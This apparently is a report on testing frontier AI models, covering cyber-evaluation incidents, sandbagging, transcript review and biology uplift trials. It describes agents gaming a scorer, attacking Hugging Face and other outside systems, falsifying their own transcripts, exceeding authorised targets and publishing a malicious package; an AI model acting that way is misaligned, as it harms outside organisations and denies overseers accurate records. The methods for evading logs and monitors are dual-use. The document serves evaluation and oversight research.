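Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness. Some therefore continued the attack long after they had a usable answer and looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts.

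The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version checked only the flag itself, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A stricter scorer would have rejected improperly obtained flags, but it might not have prevented the attack, since the agents were already trying to get past that kind of check.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents began the main attack on 11 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

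Broken tasks also spoil the measurement. A model that solved the other 700 tasks would score 78%, and a reader could not tell whether it missed the remaining 22% because of its own limits or because the tasks were broken. Checks like those UK AISI added after its own incident would reduce this problem, but they are difficult for tasks at the limits of what models can do, which may not have a known solution.

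As another precaution, testers can give agents a way to stop. In the cyber tests by Seah and colleagues, agents had a tool for giving up, and one model often used it long before reaching its token limit. An agent that gives up too early will score below its real ability, but it has less reason to look for a way around the task. Testers can repeat such runs and encourage the agent more.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports progress on a new test of how models respond to difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are the developer's own figures, and they seem to conflict with UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier models. Different tests may provoke different behaviour. A model may also stay within the authorised target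 because it recognises that the test is checking whether it will.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness can move a score in either direction. A model that thinks its actions have no real consequences may do things it would otherwise refuse. In the joint exercise, one agent created a false identity for a social security application, while advising that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In a capability test, this makes the model's capabilities easier to elicit. Evaluation awareness can also lower a score through sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can because a high score would conflict with some objective.

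Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 99.6% on one task and 100% on two others. In 52% of the samples, however, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. Comparison samples without the incentive showed no such signs.

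The high scores are good evidence that the model did not sandbag in this test. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the incentive was real, because it may have been trying to pass a test of honesty. The trend since then is discouraging, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also scored slightly lower on some biology tests. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, worries that sandbagging might be part of the reason, though the scores alone are not enough to tell.

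Making the test more realistic may help, but it is hard to hide every clue. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed part of its research history. UK AISI had already taken some measures to prevent this.

Human observers are probably little better than a program at detecting deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Cheating usually requires unusual actions, which a reviewer can find in the transcript. A model that sandbags only has to give a wrong answer or abandon a promising approach, and honest failures look the same. An expert might become suspicious if a model failed at something easier than what it had just done, but models also do this when they aren't sandbagging. If the model's reasoning does not mention the test, the observer has no more evidence than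 a program does. Long pauses for approval during live supervision may even suggest to the model that somebody is watching.

Comparing many runs is more promising. Testers can give a model the same tasks with and without a reason to underperform, as Apollo did, and look for a difference in the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 385 runs under each condition. Software can easily make this comparison, while a person watching individual runs would be unlikely to notice the drop. But the comparison fails if the model recognises both versions as tests and underperforms in both, or if it realises the incentive isn't real and performs normally.

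METR expects the problem to get harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious misconduct. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators cannot rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

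## Reviewing the records afterwards

Testers have to go back to the transcripts to learn how a model reached its score and to find behavior that the monitor's designers did not expect. There are usually too many transcripts to read. UK AISI's automated evaluations produce thousands, many of them dozens of pages long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had too many to read by hand when it searched its evaluations for cheating, so it used language models to review them.

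### From search terms to a model that sorts

UK AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching transcripts. It uses scanners, which are either fixed text patterns or language models that answer a question about each transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains the method through an example in which models scored unexpectedly low on capture-the-flag tasks.

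The researchers began by reading a small selection of transcripts. In several, the agent had declined an important step as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. To see how common this was, they searched all the agents' messages for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but models refuse in many ways, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

They then had a language model read each transcript in full and sort it into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. In early trials on small batches, the sorter sometimes carried on with the cyber task instead of classifying it, so the researchers had to clarify its instructions. Sorters can also report things that aren't in the transcript or miss something in the middle of a long one.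 Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend splitting long transcripts and making the sorter cite the passage that supports its answer.

A researcher checked the sorter against 400 transcripts labelled by hand. In identifying whether the agent had refused, the sorter achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of flagged transcripts that are correct with the share of real refusals that the sorter finds. The sorter also chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time.

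Other sorters may do much worse, because refusals are relatively easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues note that models detect explicit signs of misconduct better than subtle ones, and the judges in the joint testing exercise disagreed with people far more often about whether an agent had behaved safely. The researchers also used the hand-labelled transcripts to refine one of the definitions, then retested the sorter on the same transcripts, which is a weaker test than using new ones.

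People also need to check some of the transcripts that the sorter did not flag. If they read only the flagged ones, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. How many transcripts to label is still an open question.

Human readers can learn more by choosing runs with unusual features. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, which may contain a forbidden shortcut, and runs that ended close to a limit. They also suggest looking at models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. UK AISI found refusals and faulty tool use when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests.

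### Following one very long run

Sorting is less useful when a single run is too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on Inspect Scout that lays out a whole run on a timeline. Some of the timeline, such as token use and messages from human operators, comes directly from the log. A language model labels what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories the testers defined. Reviewers can click on a label to see the original passage.

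The researchers tried Transect on a test in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents that the main agent had delegated work to. The timeline showed that about three quarters of the tokens were spent on writing and reviewing the manuscript. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

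The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling model may have missed some because it could give each output only one main label. The model labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues caution that this agreement does not show the labels are right, since a model can misread a category the same way five times. They would need labels from human experts to test that, and they had not collected any for this run.

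The choice of model, categories and unit of analysis can also change the findings. Transect stores these choices along with the model's answers, so another evaluator can examine how the first one reached a conclusion.

Transect can also trace work that passes between agents. In this run, it found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but it could not determine the purpose of 558 of them. Reviewers can use these traces to decide where to look, but they still have to read the exchanges to find out whether the agents were cooperating on something forbidden.

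### Anthropic's search through its old runs

Anthropic began searching its 141,006 runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. That day, it found transcripts suggesting that models had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents at Irregular, in six runs. The earliest known at that point dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

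Anthropic had used AI agents to search the many transcripts quickly, but the search missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This raised the count to seven runs, and the first known break-in was about three months earlier than Anthropic had thought.

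These transcripts were missing from the material under review, so even a perfect reader would not have found the incident. Checking the list of runs Anthropic had started against the list of runs it had searched might have revealed the gap.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. One person working full-time at ten minutes per transcript would have needed more than 750 years to read these, so Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says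 that almost no other developer could have run a search on this scale.

The result is reassuring about the kind of incident Anthropic was looking for, but finding already known incidents is a weak test of a search. Even if nobody had known about the four incidents beforehand, finding all of them would be statistically compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents. The first stage would also have missed any misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

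Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The larger scan did find that run, so whether a review catches an incident depends partly on what the reviewer looks for and how it treats the agent's explanations.

### How many runs a spot check has to cover

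Suppose a reviewer had searched the original 141,006 runs by reading a random sample. If *N* is the number of runs, *k* the number that contain an incident and *n* the number the reviewer reads, the chance of reading at least one run with an incident is approximately 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. If six runs contain an incident, the reviewer needs to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of reading at least one of the six.

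| Runs read at random | Time at ten minutes each | Chance of reading at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 36% |
| 55,400 | 9,233 hours | 95% |

This assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they noticed only half, they would need to read about 111,000 runs for the same chance of finding one.

A reviewer who found one incident could still miss the other two, because four of the six runs belonged to the same incident. A random sample of 55,400 runs has a 39% chance of including the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package, and a 13% chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents. To have a 95% chance of covering all three, the reviewer would have to read about 137,000 runs, nearly all of them.

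Reviewers therefore learn very little about rare incidents from a small spot check. If a reviewer reads 300 random runs and finds nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all runs contain an incident. In an archive of this size, about 1,400 runs could still contain one.

Spot checks work much better for common problems. The lowest rate of attempted cheating that UK AISI measured in its July study was 7.8% of runs. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 37 random transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Random samples are also better for estimating how common a problem is, because a selection of suspicious runs would exaggerate its frequency.

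When incidents are rare, testers can filter the runs before reading them. Suppose a filter for outside connections keeps 2% of the 141,006 runs, including five of the six with an incident. A person could read all 2,820 filtered runs in 470 hours and find those five. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 1,270 runs chosen at random from the filtered set, compared with about 55,400 from the full archive.

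The filter's advantage is the share of incident runs it keeps divided by the share of all runs it keeps, which here is 83% divided by 2%, or about 42. If the filter kept the same 2% of all runs but only half of the incident runs, incidents would still be 25 times as common in the material left to read. Targeted search does better than random reading whenever this ratio is above one, but it requires a trace that testers can specify beforehand, such as a connection to a public address. Deliberate underperformance may leave no such trace.

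The drawback is that reviewers will miss any incident in a run the filter has discarded. As with OpenAI's random checks of cleared activity, reading a sample of the discarded runs will rarely find an isolated miss. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would have a 0.7% chance of including the sixth incident run. It makes more sense to use several filters that search different evidence, such as network records and the agent's own messages, and to plant a few known cases to test whether each filter finds them.

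### When AI agents analyse the evidence

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident started with about 1,300 transcripts that were already likely to be relevant, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing these and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

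The investigators describe the analysis agents as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

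Checking the agents' analysis was difficult because they wrote well over a thousand pages, and short excerpts from the transcripts made little sense without context. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did some of the analysis, also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected a lie.

The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI help. Their individual stories about agents deserve particular caution because the analysis agents selected and summarised many of them, and the investigators could not always read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

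To test how complete their records were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is useful for estimating a large share like this, but a search for one rare event would need a far larger sample. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

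They also found that agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts in places, although all the cases they found were small in scale.

Testers therefore need to keep logs where the tested model cannot write to them. The harness can send each entry immediately to separate storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes or deletions. The credentials for that storage should be out of the model's reach, even if it escapes the sandbox. A second record from an independent source, such as a network gateway, helps reviewers check whether the entries were accurate when written. For example, reviewers can investigate an outside connection that the gateway recorded but the transcript does not show.

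### What review recovers and what it finds too late

A person watching a run live sees it only once, but reviewers can return to any point in the transcript, run the model again from there, and change its input. Anthropic did this after its July disclosure and revised its conclusions.

In July, it had judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. After the longer review, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the results of individual actions without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Edits that made it more obvious that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5 from attacking, unless the evidence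 was unambiguous.

In most of the reruns, the internal research model continued the attack it had originally broken off, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Somebody watching the original run could not have discovered this.

Long runs are also easier to review afterwards than to watch live. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a live observer would have had to stay alert for the decisive moments. If the testers have kept the transcripts, a reviewer can start from the outcome and work backwards, or return months later with a new question.

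But reviewing the records afterwards doesn't protect the people affected while the run is under way. Someone approving each step could have refused to let Mythos 5 publish its package, although the low refusal rate in Anthropic's coding study suggests many people might have approved it. By the time Anthropic read the transcript, other people's computers had already run the package. Until Anthropic contacted them, the organisations it managed to reach in July had no reason to replace the stolen credentials or check what the models had accessed.

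Reviewing the records soon after a test can still prevent later harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from the same partner. If Anthropic had found the January incident within days and checked the partner's other tests for open internet connections, it could probably have prevented the three that followed.

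## Biological and chemical tests moved away from the laboratory bench

A cyber test can run entirely on a computer, but making a pathogen or a poison takes physical work. Letting an amateur try it would be too dangerous, so testers use safer substitutes. Each step away from the bench exposes fewer people to physical hazards but also leaves out some of the difficulties that stop amateurs.

### Six substitutes for the real task

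The table runs from the most distant substitute to the closest.

| Test | Who is still exposed | What it no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | People who write and check the questions, to hazardous knowledge | Whether a novice would know what to ask, or could act on the answer |
| Planning tasks that experts or models score | Human graders, who read any plan that would work | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
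| AI agents using biological software | People who review the designs and transcripts | Whether a design works outside the computer |
| Harmless stand-in experiments | Participants and staff, to ordinary laboratory accidents | Obtaining dangerous material and surviving contact with it |
| Robotic or remotely operated laboratories | Technicians who load, clean and repair the machines | Manual skill |
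| Supervised trials with people at the bench | Participants and staff, who may also learn sensitive skills | Setting up a laboratory and buying materials in secret |

The order is approximate. A robotic laboratory handles real materials, but it removes the person whose skill is being tested. Supervised trials use harmless stand-ins, as some smaller experiments do, and differ from those experiments mainly in covering more of the task.

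SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Planning tasks are more demanding because the model has to put all the steps together. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, UK AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. A protocol's score depends on the grader, who may pass a plan that would fail in the laboratory.

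Tests of agents give the model software tools. The surrounding software can make a model more capable, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that it can also enable help that the bare model would refuse to give. A written test of the bare model may therefore understate what the model can do as an agent.

The hard part of designing a stand-in experiment is choosing the task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) put safety first. The task should involve no hazardous material, and no likely mistake should create any. This excludes tasks whose harmless ingredients become dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. The rule is probably hardest to satisfy in chemistry. The task should also be too hard for most people without AI, resemble what an attacker would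 need to do, split into parts that people can attempt separately, and produce results that an instrument can measure.

Making these tests safer also makes them less realistic. Replacing a real pathogen with a harmless stand-in, for example, removes the difficulty of avoiding infection. Success at the harmless task therefore shows that a person has some of the necessary skills, but not that they could complete the dangerous version.

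### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. Before assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using such models.

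The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure a quantity of RNA. The core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production models the work of making a virus from its known genetic code. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

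The team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so completing all of them would not produce a dangerous virus. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups, so assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that a participant's chance of completing the sequence is the product of their chances on the three tasks. That chance was therefore very low in both groups, and a little luck could change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

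The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The team did not preregister this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

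Participants with AI also tended to get further. The team tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached each of 21 steps. Some participants might have finished if the trial had run longer than eight weeks, but how many is unknown.

The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to finish, but weak evidence against a smaller effect.

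### The same generation of models on written questions

The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3. According to METR (2026), it had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written questions about failed experiments in the experts' own specialties.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because its novices used many of the same models but did all their work on a computer ("in silico"). The 57 participants worked through eight sets of biology problems for up to 13 hours at a time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. Across all eight sets, the paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4, which is fairer to compare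 with the 1.42 from the laboratory.

Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in how many people succeed without AI. When only 5% do, AI can easily triple the rate. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without AI, so even perfect help could have multiplied the rate by only 1.8.

Hands-on skill is the usual explanation for the rest. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes how much even pipetting, the routine transfer of small amounts of liquid, depends on feel. Students sometimes attempt it more than 50 times before it works. So few participants in the Active Site trial passed the pipetting task at first that on the second day the team added an easier standard for moving on. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do.

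A novice may also fail to notice that something has gone wrong. An experienced biologist can see that cells in a dish are unhealthy, but a model receives only what the user types or photographs, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. In early sessions at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues saw volunteers repeatedly get instructions from a version of ChatGPT to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone standing at the machine would notice this mistake immediately, but someone grading the same advice on paper would need to know the machine to catch it.

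Mistakes also take longer to correct in a laboratory. A person who gets a bad answer on a written test can ask again within seconds, whereas a failed experiment may delay the work by days. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, which suggests that good advice saves time.

Motivation is harder to assess. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the team counted them as failures. A determined attacker might persist longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial did not allow. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

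However, a lack of manual skill was only part of the cause. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet it had a high success rate and showed the clearest benefit from AI. DNA assembly depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about these. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but they were no quicker to order the correct materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

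The cause of the gap affects predictions about newer models. Better models could narrow the gap if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, even if novices' manual skills did not improve, but they would change little if poor manual skills were the whole problem.

The written scores may also have been high because experts had phrased the questions. A novice has to work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so novices were failing to use some of the models' ability even before any laboratory work began. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

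### Running an uplift trial at a distance

Zhang and colleagues' tasks need only a computer, so people could do them from anywhere, but most participants who did the written tasks were staff working in person. The table compares this trial with the two laboratory trials.

| Trial | Participants | Longest task or sequence | Success with AI | Success without AI | What could reveal forbidden AI use |
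|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | 13 hours at a computer | Just over 17% of answers | About 5% of answers | Logs from the trial's own AI platform |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Three days in a laboratory | 3 of 5 people at the first attempt | 1 of 5 people at the first attempt | Staff who watched throughout |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 4 of 77 people | 5 of 76 people | Supplied devices, blocked websites and activity logs |

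The computer-based result is less solid than the number of participants suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, and the other 47 typically did one coding task each. On the longest task, participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI gave no advantage there because they had given everyone the key research paper. If so, AI had mostly been helping people find information, and that help is less useful when their main difficulty is something else.

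The Los Alamos pilot is much too small to show whether AI helped. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which kept the experiment moving but hid where they would have given up.

Forbidden AI use by the internet-only group is probably the most serious problem for a remote trial, and it always makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by *R*, and a share *c* of that group secretly uses it with equal success. The measured uplift is then *R* / (1 + *c*(*R* − 1)). If the true uplift is 3.4, secret use by 10% of the group lowers the measured figure to 2.7, and use by half the group lowers it to 1.5.

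Active Site could limit this because it controlled the room, the devices and the network. It blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and messaging services for everyone, but four of the 76 internet-only participants later admitted to using AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recorded every request to the models on their platform, but they could not rule out that people had used a model elsewhere. Some participants also found test questions posted online.

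Low effort by participants makes a difference between groups harder to detect. If a fifth of each group gives up and scores zero, the ratio between the groups' success rates stays the same, but both rates fall and the trial needs more people. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess and their confidence every 30 minutes, which leaves a record of whether they were working. They paid most of those doing written tasks by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, which removed a reason to cheat but perhaps also a reason to try hard.

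Remote organisers also have to trust that a participant is a novice and is the person doing the work. An expert posing as a novice makes AI look less useful if placed in the internet-only group and more useful if placed in the AI group. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. A short supervised test of basic knowledge at the start, followed by occasional identity checks, would catch some impostors, although a participant could still get help from someone off camera.

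Letting participants work from home can also spread hazardous knowledge. Active Site's participants used unfiltered models only during sessions, on devices the trial supplied. Someone at home could photograph the screen or keep the answers. Remote organisers could leave the safety filters on, but they would then be measuring the model and its safeguards together. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, but some of them may never have asked for anything the models would refuse.

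### When software runs the laboratory

An automated laboratory seems to allow tests of physical work without putting novices near the materials. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet (about 5,600 square metres). A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and software converts it into commands for the instruments. The software simulates the experiment and checks it for hazards before anything runs. Mobile robots then carry samples between stations.

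Other groups have built smaller, specialized systems. Sargent and colleagues run seven self-driving laboratories, which choose and carry out successive experiments on subjects from inorganic materials to medicinal chemistry. In one project, scientists could inspect and directly edit what a machine-learning model had learned, so their expertise also shaped the result.

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes a system, built by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that can make, copy and read DNA and RNA for several users at once. The researchers argue that earlier autonomous laboratories handled only simple workflows with a single objective, and they want theirs to serve non-specialists.

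*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats models' successes so far in directing such equipment as evidence of what they can do in limited settings. ChemCrow, an earlier system that gave a language model 18 chemistry tools, planned and carried out selected syntheses, but it used a workflow that experts had designed. The survey also describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that tested single agents and teams of agents on designing, running and analysing experiments. Agents that answered questions about the subject well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

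The gap between written tests and laboratory work therefore appears even when no human hands are involved. This supports the conclusion from the DNA assembly task that manual skill explains only part of the gap.

Success in an automated laboratory is weak evidence of what an ordinary person could do with the same model. The machines replace manual skill, the building supplies the equipment, and specialists keep everything working. Someone in a garage has none of these, so the result would overstate the danger. The result is more relevant if the laboratory accepts work from outside customers, because the main barrier is then the operator's checks on who is ordering an experiment and why. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

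Testers could measure this risk more directly by asking novices to run a harmless stand-in experiment through an automated laboratory, half of them with a model's help and half without. Participants would never touch the materials. The test would show whether AI helps an untrained customer get results from the machines, but not whether that customer could have obtained access to them.

Connecting a model to equipment creates a hazard that written tests lack, because an automated laboratory may carry out the model's mistake immediately, while a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. A person told to press a button that does not exist will stop and look for it, but a machine will probably execute any valid command, even a mistaken one. There may also be nobody close enough to notice a smell, as the researcher at Vinca did.

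Simulating the experiment first can catch some of these mistakes, but only those involving hazards the designers anticipated. An experiment can also pass a check for leaks or overheating and still make something dangerous, so the operator needs a separate check of what it will produce.

The stop command needs more thought than in a cyber test, because ending the program could leave a heater on or a container open. The command has to bring the equipment to a safe state, and technicians who open the machine afterwards need to know what is inside. Because the model in a dangerous capability evaluation may have no safeguards, it seems sensible to stock the laboratory only with materials that stay harmless in any combination.

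### Whether trials with people are still necessary

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that testers should measure how much harm people can do with a model, since testing the model alone leaves out the user. They define uplift, *U*, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. They also recommend testing the AI by itself to find out what the person contributes. This is easy for tasks done on a computer, but tasks at the laboratory bench require a robot.

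The Active Site trial supports their case. Anyone relying on written test scores in mid-2025 would have expected AI to help novices a great deal, and the panel of experts and forecasters thought it would more than double the completion rate. Only a trial with people at the bench could show that the panel had probably overestimated the danger.

The strongest reply is that human trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that large human trials can take months and that repeating one for every model would be impractical. They propose using past trials to learn how scores on written tests relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted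 uplift is too high.

This would save a great deal of work, but each trial gives only one measurement of uplift for one set of models, and a formula that combines several written tests needs many such measurements. A formula based on only a few could fit past results perfectly and still be wrong about the next model. Newer models may also fail in different ways, which would change the relationship between written scores and laboratory results.

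A trial's cost depends heavily on how small an effect it has to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The Active Site trial was large enough for that, since its interval excludes anything above 2.62. A similar trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people would try, because a small increase in each person's chance adds up over thousands of attempts.

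Human trials also put people at risk. Harmless stand-ins keep the physical danger low, but a trial may still teach participants skills useful for making a weapon. Organisers can reduce this risk by teaching only disconnected parts of the work, as Active Site did, although the trial then provides weaker evidence of whether anyone could complete all of it.

Shorter trials of single tasks may be the best compromise. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. If half of unaided participants can do a task, about 100 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. For a sequence that only 6.6% complete, the same chance would require about 1,800 per group. Testers could start with choosing the materials for DNA assembly, the step where the models gave the worst advice. Novices can do that at a desk, so a repeat with newer models would need no laboratory.

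## Tests that involve persuasion or harmful material

Organisers of a biology trial can replace a pathogen with something harmless. A persuasion trial with human participants is harder to make safe, because it works only if the model's words change what somebody thinks or does. Persuasion trials expose the participants who talk to the model, while tests for harmful material, such as violent images or abusive text, mainly expose the staff who have to provoke, view and judge the output.

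Software can reduce both kinds of exposure, but with different drawbacks. Testers lose a human judge when a model replaces a staff member, and they lose the person whose reaction they wanted to measure when it replaces a participant.

### A model in the participant's place

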